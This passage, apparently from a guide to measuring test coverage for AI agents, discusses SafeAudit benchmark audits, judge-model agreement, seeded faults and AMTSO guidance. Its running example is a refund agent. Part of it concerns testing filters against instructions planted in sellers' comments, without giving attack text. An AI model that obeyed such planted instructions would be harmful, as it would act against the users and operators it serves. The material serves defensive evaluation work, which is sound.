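A reviewer can also look for omissions by generating new cases. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, do this for safety benchmarks with a method called SafeAudit. Their idea is that if a benchmark covers a kind of failure, a rule learned from the benchmark should also prevent that failure in new cases. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the descriptions of an agent's tools and lists 25 unsafe patterns. Each has a user's goal, a chain of tool calls and a point where the chain goes wrong, for example because a later step relies on out-of-date data from an earlier one.
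2. The model turns each pattern into 20 realistic requests, varying the user's role and how much authority the user gives the agent. This produces 500 cases.
3. For each case in the existing benchmark, a model writes a rule starting with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" that prevents the failure when added to the agent's instructions. A program selects a small set of rules that together deal with the benchmark's cases, and people remove duplicates. This left between 7 and 20 rules per environment.
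4. The program runs the new cases with the rules and removes a case once a judge model rates the agent's behaviour as safe. The uncovered rate is the share of the 500 cases that are still unsafe at the end.

In one pattern, a user asks an email agent to forward financial results to the billing head. The contact search returns an employee and an external contractor with similar titles, and the agent sends the file to the contractor. A refund agent could make a similar mistake if a customer asked for a refund to "the same card as last time" and the agent's memory still held the number of a cancelled card.

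The researchers audited three benchmarks, with four environments from each. The table shows the average uncovered rate across the four environments:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

The paper's main claim is that existing benchmarks leave more than 20 percent of unsafe patterns uncovered. That holds for 19 of the 36 combinations of environment and model, and for none of the 12 that involve AgentHarm. With the same number of cases, SafeAudit had a higher uncovered rate than both simpler generators in 31 of the 36 combinations.

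The uncovered rate isn't the share of all unsafe behaviour that a benchmark misses, because the researchers instructed the generator to discard patterns that simple rules would block, which made the new cases hard by design. The rate also depends on the agent. On five Agent-SafetyBench environments, it was 7 to 13 percent with GPT-5 and 28 to 46 percent with Qwen3-32B. The researchers partly attribute GPT-5's low rates to its ability to apply the rules to unfamiliar cases. An agent can also disobey a rule that covers the case, since the rules are only text in its instructions.

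The number of rules may matter too. The paper's algorithm tries each rule separately, so every added rule gives a case another chance to be judged safe. If an agent behaved unsafely 90 percent of the time whatever the rule, 48 percent of cases would be judged unsafe under all seven rules in a list of seven, but only 12 percent would be judged unsafe under all 20 in a list of 20. A benchmark with a longer list of rules would then look more complete.

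For the refund agent, the cases that still fail are more useful than the rate. The team can derive rules from its own failed tests, add them to the agent's instructions and generate new requests. Each request that still leads to a wrong payment is a candidate for the test suite once a person has checked that it is realistic.

### Did the tests exercise what their labels claim?

A test plan describes intended variation, meaning the values each test is supposed to contain. Coverage should count realised variation, meaning the values that reached the part of the system under test. The two can differ for many reasons:

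| Intended value | What may go wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory message | The generator writes "It didn't come on Monday. It came on Tuesday, cracked", which is consistent | Ask a person to label the message without seeing the intended label |
| Invalid UTF-8 | The test program repairs the text before sending it | Compare the bytes that arrive at the harness |
| Instruction in the seller's comment | The harness cuts the comment off before the instruction | Search for the instruction in the text sent to the model |
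| Memory note | The agent never retrieves the note | Search for the note in the text sent to the model |
| Timeout after payment | The stand-in tool answers just within the time limit | Compare the times in the trace |

SafeAudit's program discards cases that aren't valid JSON, and its prompts specify realistic data that suits the available tools. These steps help make a case runnable, but they can't confirm that the request contains the intended ambiguity.

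Wrong labels quickly reduce coverage in a pairwise suite because many pairs appear in only one test. Each value in a test of the six original factors belongs to five pairs, so ten wrong labels could remove up to 50 pairs. A suite with reported coverage of 100 percent could then cover as little as 77 percent.

If a filter removes a planted instruction before the model sees it, the team can count the test towards coverage of the filter but not towards coverage of the model's response to the attack.

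The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) addresses a similar problem in its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products*, a draft for review dated 18 June 2026, which covers products that protect agents, such as filters and monitors. The draft normally accepts an attack as a valid test only if the harm can occur in the same environment with the product switched off. An attack can also stop working, for example because the server that should receive stolen data is unreachable or because a model update stops the attack before the product acts. AMTSO therefore advises testers to run the scenarios without protection before the test and, ideally, again afterwards. If the model refuses by itself, testers should report the refusal but give the product no credit for it.

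To test a filter on sellers' comments, the team should first run each attack with the filter off. If the agent ignores the planted instruction anyway, a pass with the filter on is not evidence that the filter works. Requiring each attack to succeed first would be too strict for testing the whole agent, because an agent that resisted every attack would have no valid tests. For whole-agent tests, it is enough to show that the planted instruction reached the model and that the agent had the tools to carry it out.

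### Can a model judge decide what counts as covered?

A language model often decides whether a trace exercises an obligation or breaks a rule, so the reviewer needs to know how often it agrees with people. A single percentage can mislead when violations are rare. Suppose people and a judge model both label 200 traces from the refund agent:

| | People find a violation | People find none |
|---|---|---|
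| Judge finds a violation | 12 | 10 |
| Judge finds none | 8 | 170 |

They agree on 182 traces, or 91 percent, but the judge misses 8 of the 20 violations. A judge that never reported a violation would agree with people 90 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 81.2 percent, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.812) ÷ (1 − 0.812), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewer should also ask for the error rate on each kind of label, because missing a violation and raising a false alarm have different consequences.

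False positives are a particular problem for coverage, because one positive verdict is enough to mark an obligation as covered. If a judge wrongly reports in 5 percent of traces that an instruction's condition occurred, there is an 87 percent chance that it will do so at least once in 40 traces. A person or code should therefore confirm at least one trace for every obligation counted as covered, which is much less work than checking every verdict.

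Changing the judge can change the results. SafeAudit's usual judge, a small model trained to assess agents' behaviour, has a reported accuracy of 91.5 percent. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge the safety tests instead, the uncovered rate fell from 56.4 to 45.8 percent in the email environment and rose from 37.8 to 43.6 percent in the banking one. SafeAudit found more than the simplest generator under both judges, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the percentages.

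Human labels also need checking. Two people should label the same sample independently before discussing it, because a judge can't be expected to agree with people more than people agree with each other. If people disagree often, the obligation's wording is probably unclear.

### Would the tests detect a fault?

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, start from the problem that the set of faults in a program is usually unknowable. Testers can get around this by seeding (deliberately inserting) faults, as mutation tools do in code. For an agent, the seeded faults should also affect its instructions and tools:

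| Seeded fault | Test that should detect it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the price rule | A prewritten call for 40.01 euros on the 40-euro kettle | A payment |
| Raise the limit from 100 to 1,000 euros | A prewritten call for 100.01 euros on a 150-euro order | A payment |
| Delete the instruction to ask which order the customer means | A live conversation with a customer who has two kettles | A refund without a question |
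| Make the currency optional in the tool's schema | A prewritten call with no currency | A payment in a default currency |

Tests need prewritten model replies to reliably detect faults in validators. With a live model, they might pass even after the team removes the price rule, because the model usually asks for the right amount. Detecting a deleted instruction requires a live model, however, because prewritten replies don't change when the instructions do.

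Some seeded faults do not affect payments. If the agent's instructions and the harness both limit refunds to 100 euros, deleting the limit from the instructions does not change what the customer receives, although the trace may contain more rejected calls. The team should look at each undetected fault before deciding that the tests are weak.

Tests with prewritten replies can use the same rule as mutation testing. A test detects a fault if it passes on the original agent and fails on the altered version. That rule doesn't work for live tests. Suppose the unaltered agent fails each of 40 live tests 5 percent of the time. If the team runs the suite once on the agent and once on an identical copy, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one test will pass on the agent and fail on the copy, which would count as detecting a fault even though nothing was altered.

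A better approach is to choose the relevant test in advance and compare how often the original and altered agents fail it. Suppose the original agent refunds a kettle without asking in 1 of 20 runs and the altered agent does so in 8 of 20. If the fault had no effect, the chance of a difference at least that large in this direction would be about 1 percent, so the team can count the fault as detected. The team should also include an unaltered copy among the faulty versions, without telling whoever analyses the results, to see how often the procedure raises a false alarm.

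The score depends on which faults the team seeds. For example, a suite may detect 19 of 20 deleted validators but miss every fault in which a changed tool description confuses the model. Someone who hasn't seen the tests should choose the faults and include errors from past incidents that the team has since fixed.

### Does coverage predict fault detection?

Seeding faults takes time, so teams would like to use coverage as a substitute. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) examined whether coverage predicts effectiveness for large Java programs, using seeded faults to measure each suite's effectiveness. The correlation was moderate to high when suite size was ignored, but usually low to moderate among suites with the same number of tests. Stricter kinds of code coverage didn't predict effectiveness any better. According to It Will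 Never Work in Theory (2021), a blog about software research, the number of tests has most of the predictive value.

Earlier studies had reached different conclusions. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) summarises one that found coverage a better predictor than suite size and another that found both important. Holding suite size constant also removes one of the main ways coverage rises in practice, since teams usually increase coverage by adding tests. Such a comparison shows which of two equally large suites is better, but *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) reports that developers seldom compare suites and more often have to judge a single one. That study used tests from many open-source projects and found that statement coverage, the share of program statements the tests run, was the best predictor of how many seeded faults the tests detected.

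Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring how well a set of test goals represents a particular fault, and using that to estimate the chance that tests meeting the goals will detect it. For the refund agent, testing every branch of the price rule would be a good goal for finding an error in that rule but a poor one for finding a misread message.

The results differ again when language models write the tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, giving them either the faulty or the corrected version of each method. With correct code, some coverage measures and the mutation score helped to show which models wrote tests that would catch real bugs, even among suites of the same size. With faulty code, coverage was unreliable because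 a test written from that code can treat the fault as correct behaviour. Mutation testing was unusable with faulty code because it needs tests that pass on that code, which excludes the tests that expose the bug.

If a team asks a coding agent to write tests for its harness, those tests could confirm mistakes such as a missing rule on gift cards.

Coverage is also a weak indicator of test quality once it is close to 100 percent. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), most suites had nearly full coverage, but their mutation scores varied. The correlation between coverage and mutation score was only 0.11 for lines and 0.10 for branches.

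The evidence is more favourable for coverage of input combinations. The combinatorial testing study that listed the three models of grep used more than 270,000 test suites on eight conventional programs with 912 faults. Three-way coverage was the best predictor of how many faults a suite detected, accounting on average for about 59 percent of the variation. Pairwise coverage tended to reach 100 percent too early to separate good suites from better ones, while coverage at four-way or higher was less sensitive because there were so many combinations.

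The average hides large differences. Three-way coverage accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in one scenario with grep and 4 percent or less in one with the compression program gzip. There are also reasons to think the average is too favourable:

- The suites ranged from 2 to 50 tests, and the analysis pooled them, so it didn't control for size as Inozemtseva and Holmes had.
- For three of the programs, including the Linux kernel, a fault counted as detected if a test contained a particular combination of values. Part of the link between coverage and detection was therefore true by definition.
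- The researchers left out faults that depended on missing parameters, so the results don't show how much damage an incomplete input model does.

The study supports using three-way coverage to compare test suites for the refund harness. But none of the eight programs uses a language model to choose its actions, so the study gives no reason to expect the same relationship between coverage and fault detection when the fault is in how the model reads a message. Live tests therefore still need seeded faults.

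### What an outsider needs to repeat the measurement

The team should keep enough information for someone else to recalculate the coverage and run the tests again:

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model, sampling settings, prompt, harness, tool schemas and judge, with the dates of the runs |
| Input model | Every factor and value, with its source |
| Exclusions | Every combination left out, with the reason |
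| Test inputs | Exact messages, files and prewritten replies, the starting state of orders and memory, and the random seeds for any generator |
| Traces | What the model received, what it wrote, every tool call and result, for every run |
| Verdicts | The judge's decisions, and the sample that people labelled |
| Failures | Failed, discarded and repeated runs, and the seeded faults that no test detected |

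An outsider who recounts coverage from the stored traces should get exactly the same figure. Rerunning the tests should produce some variation, because a random seed (a number that makes a generator repeat the same sequence of choices) can recreate the test messages but usually can't make a hosted model repeat its replies. If the agent responded correctly in 180 of 200 runs the first time, 170 in the repeat could easily be chance, but 160 would need an explanation.

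AMTSO's draft calls for much of the same information. It recommends that testers report how outcomes varied across repeated runs, instead of a single pass or fail, and disclose any departure from the published method, but it lets them choose the number of runs. It includes an "inconclusive" category for runs with contradictory or incomplete evidence, which is better than dropping those runs without disclosure. The draft also calls for synthetic or approved data, so the marketplace shouldn't give real customers' messages to an outside reviewer.

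### When a coverage figure goes out of date

A change to the agent may affect only some of the evidence:

| Change | What the team can usually keep | What it has to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Input model, tests with prewritten replies | All live runs and the coverage calculated from their traces |
| New prompt | Tests of the eligibility rules | Live runs, and the list of instructions to cover |
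| New tool | Direct tests of the existing tools | Input model, tool coverage, forbidden links and live runs |
| Changed tool schema | Tests of unrelated rules | Prewritten replies, boundary values and live runs |
| New refund policy | Tests of parsing and decoding | Factors, expected responses and rule tests |
| New judge | Traces | Verdicts, and agreement with people |

Adding a tool can change how the agent handles refunds, even if the tool isn't meant for refunds. If the marketplace adds a tool for issuing store credit, the model may start offering credit to customers who asked for money. The drop in tool coverage from five of five to five of six is easy to see, but no percentage shows that the old live results have also become unreliable.

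A provider may update a rented model without renaming it. AMTSO warns that results may not carry over from one model release to another. Repeating the baseline after a test, as AMTSO advises, helps catch an update during the run. Between tests, the team can run a small fixed set of requests every day and compare the agent's tool calls with earlier ones. If the calls shift noticeably, the team should treat the live part of its coverage figure as out of date until it reruns the full suite.
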